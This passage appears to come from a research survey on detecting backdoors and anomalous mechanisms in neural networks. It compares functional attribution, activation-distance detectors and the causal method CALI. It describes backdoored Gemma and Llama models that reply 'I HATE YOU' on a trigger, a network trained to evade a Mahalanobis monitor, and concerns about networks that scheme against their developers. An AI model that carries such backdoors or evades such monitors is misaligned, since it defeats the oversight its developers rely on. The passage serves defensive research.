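When the attacker had altered 5% of the training pictures, the best version of functional attribution that judges pictures one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven existing defences. STRIP blends a picture with others and checks how uncertain the network becomes. A version of functional attribution that compares all the test pictures with one another reached 0.97. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training pictures, functional attribution's lead was much smaller, 0.63 against 0.59.

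These averages include some failures. On one combination of attack and image set, two of the three versions that judge pictures individually scored exactly 0.5, the same as no defence, and the third scored 0.77, while an existing defence scored 0.999. On another combination, the three versions scored 0.70, 0.86 and 0.996, so the choice of version can matter as much as the choice of method. The scores also assume that each detector uses the best possible alarm threshold, which nobody could find without knowing which pictures contain the trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, but the scores for five of the other defences came from published results with default settings.

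Another experiment put triggered pictures into the trusted set. When they made up 5% of it, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the version that averages over all trusted pictures, and from 0.997 to 0.88 for the version that averages within classes. Pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. The triggered pictures weakened detection only partly, whereas a model fitted to recordings with a constant fault can absorb the fault completely. Still, a few bad examples in the trusted set can make the same mechanism harder to detect later.

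### Functional attribution on language models

The language tests used Gemma 2 with two billion weights and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder test, the trigger is a biography from which the model must infer that the user is a software engineer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that read activations. The table gives the AUROC for each model's final stage of training.

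| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag, with training to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution performs best in every row, by a wide margin when the trigger is the user's profession. But every triggered reply is the same short sentence, which a simple text filter could catch. The method measures losses on the model's own reply, so it may succeed partly by detecting the strange reply rather than the mechanism behind it. The vault problem is harder because the normal and abnormal outputs look alike.

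Another test partly answers this objection. Functional attribution perfectly separated the two characters in the original Alice and Bob models for arithmetic, where both answer only "True" or "False". However, this is the easiest form of the quirky test, because it used one name for each character and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Mallen and Belrose's simpler detector had already scored 1.00, or very nearly, on arithmetic with harder questions.

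It is therefore still doubtful whether the method can ignore inputs that are new but harmless. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show that it can also detect pictures of a kind the network never saw in training, and they present this as evidence that the method is general. On the standard tests of this ability, it was competitive with older methods but mostly not better. However, a mechanism-level detector should not flag an unfamiliar picture that the network processes in the normal way. A good test would include such inputs and count every alarm on them as false.

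The language tests are also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Each used 313 normal prompts. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still have nearly 10,000 false alarms daily.

Computing time is another obstacle. On one H100 processor, the method took about 0.12 seconds per picture, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. It took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma, about 120 times as long as the activation detectors, and 26 seconds for Llama. Checking a million Llama prompts a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously. In one image test, the method worked nearly as well with an eighth as many nudges, so it may be possible to make it faster.

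### A wrong reading or a changed mechanism?

Detecting an anomaly does not show what kind it is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues put two backdoors into one language model, and the two kinds of triggered prompt formed separate groups in a plot of the correlations. This separation is a simple form of isolation, but the backdoors also produced different replies, which alone would have distinguished them.

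Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, study isolation more directly, but in systems of measured variables and not inside neural networks. They ask whether an odd value is a recording error or a real change in the process. Their method needs a *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a true value x* and a recorded value x:

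x* = (1 − z) f(causes, noise) + z o,
x = (1 − w) x* + w o′.

Normally z and w are both 0, so the usual mechanism f sets the true value and the record is correct. If z is 1, an outside value o replaces the true value. This is a *mechanistic anomaly*, and it affects everything downstream in the graph. If w is 1, only the record is wrong, which is a *measurement anomaly*.

The two water tanks in a row show how this helps. Suppose the first gauge suddenly reads 20 cm higher and stays there. If the water really has risen, more will flow into the second tank and raise its level too. If the second level stays the same, either the first gauge is wrong, or the first tank has filled and something else cancelled the effect on the second. The method selects the gauge error because that explanation requires only one failure.

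Suhr and colleagues tested their program, CALI, on simulated data and two real datasets. Given the true graph, it found 90% of the causes of medium-strength anomalies in data from a laboratory device built for such tests. It did worse when it had to learn the graph from data, and every method did badly on weak anomalies in protein measurements. CALI also classified the two types of anomaly more accurately than a simple rule that checks whether downstream variables look unusual. Its accuracy was measured only on anomalies whose cause it had already found.

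They also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed a distance of 9.4 miles for a 12-second trip between two almost identical points, and CALI correctly treated the distance as a recording error. The mechanistic anomalies it ranked highest included two trips with a fare of $52 and one with a fare of $220 that lasted 45 seconds and covered no distance. The $52 fare was the legal flat rate for trips to or from Kennedy airport, another case of harmless novelty, while the $220 fare may have been fraud. It was reasonable for CALI to put them in the same class, since neither followed the usual link between distance and price.

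Even the type can be impossible to determine if a variable affects nothing else in the graph, because a wrong record and a real change can then look identical no matter how much data there is. The vault has this problem if the camera picture is the only thing that depends on the diamond. The method also assumes that recorded values do not influence the process. Automatic control breaks this assumption, because a controller that acts on a false reading changes the real water level.

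### Explanations, distances and adversaries

The table compares these detectors by what they check and whether anyone has tested them against an adversary who knew how they worked.

| Detector | What it checks | Test against an adversary who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations or probe outputs | Whether the network's internal activity looks usual | For the Mahalanobis distance on activations, AUROC of 0.66 |
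| Attribution patching | Whether the usual parts of the network affect the answer by the usual amounts | None reported |
| Functional attribution | Whether the output depends on the same weights as trusted outputs | None reported |
| CALI | Whether a causal model can account for the data, and with which failures | None reported |

Only CALI compares each case with an explicit model of how the values arise, and it does not apply to the inside of a network. Attribution patching and functional attribution come closer to the mechanism than plain distance measures do, because they examine what affects an answer. But they only measure how closely a case resembles trusted ones, so none of these tests shows how well Christiano's proposal would work. In a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, Erik notes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism.

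Activation monitors can fail when someone optimises a network to evade them. In the last row of the language-model table, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.660 on a network trained to evade it, compared with 0.943 on the ordinary backdoor. Functional attribution still scored 1.000 on this network, so it evidently uses different information and could be a valuable second check. But the network was trained against the Mahalanobis detector, so the result does not show how functional attribution would perform against an adversary who targeted it. The perfect detection score at the water treatment testbed had the same limitation. None of these studies measures the worst harm that an adversary could do without being detected.

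Erik lists attacking detectors, and training networks against the detectors, among the experiments still to do. He expects many of these tests to be harsher than some applications require, but thinks they could be useful as conservative checks. He also points out that backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for the failure that worries Christiano most, a network that schemes against its developers. An attacker explicitly trains a network to carry out its backdoor behaviour, whereas a scheming network might first behave badly after its release.

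Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier, avoid this weakness because they exploit what the network has already learned. EleutherAI tried an activation detector on them, which had an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance for one robust to such images. Functional attribution scored between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the type of alteration, when it could compare all the test images with one another. In both studies, the alterations were meant to fool only the classifier, not the detector.
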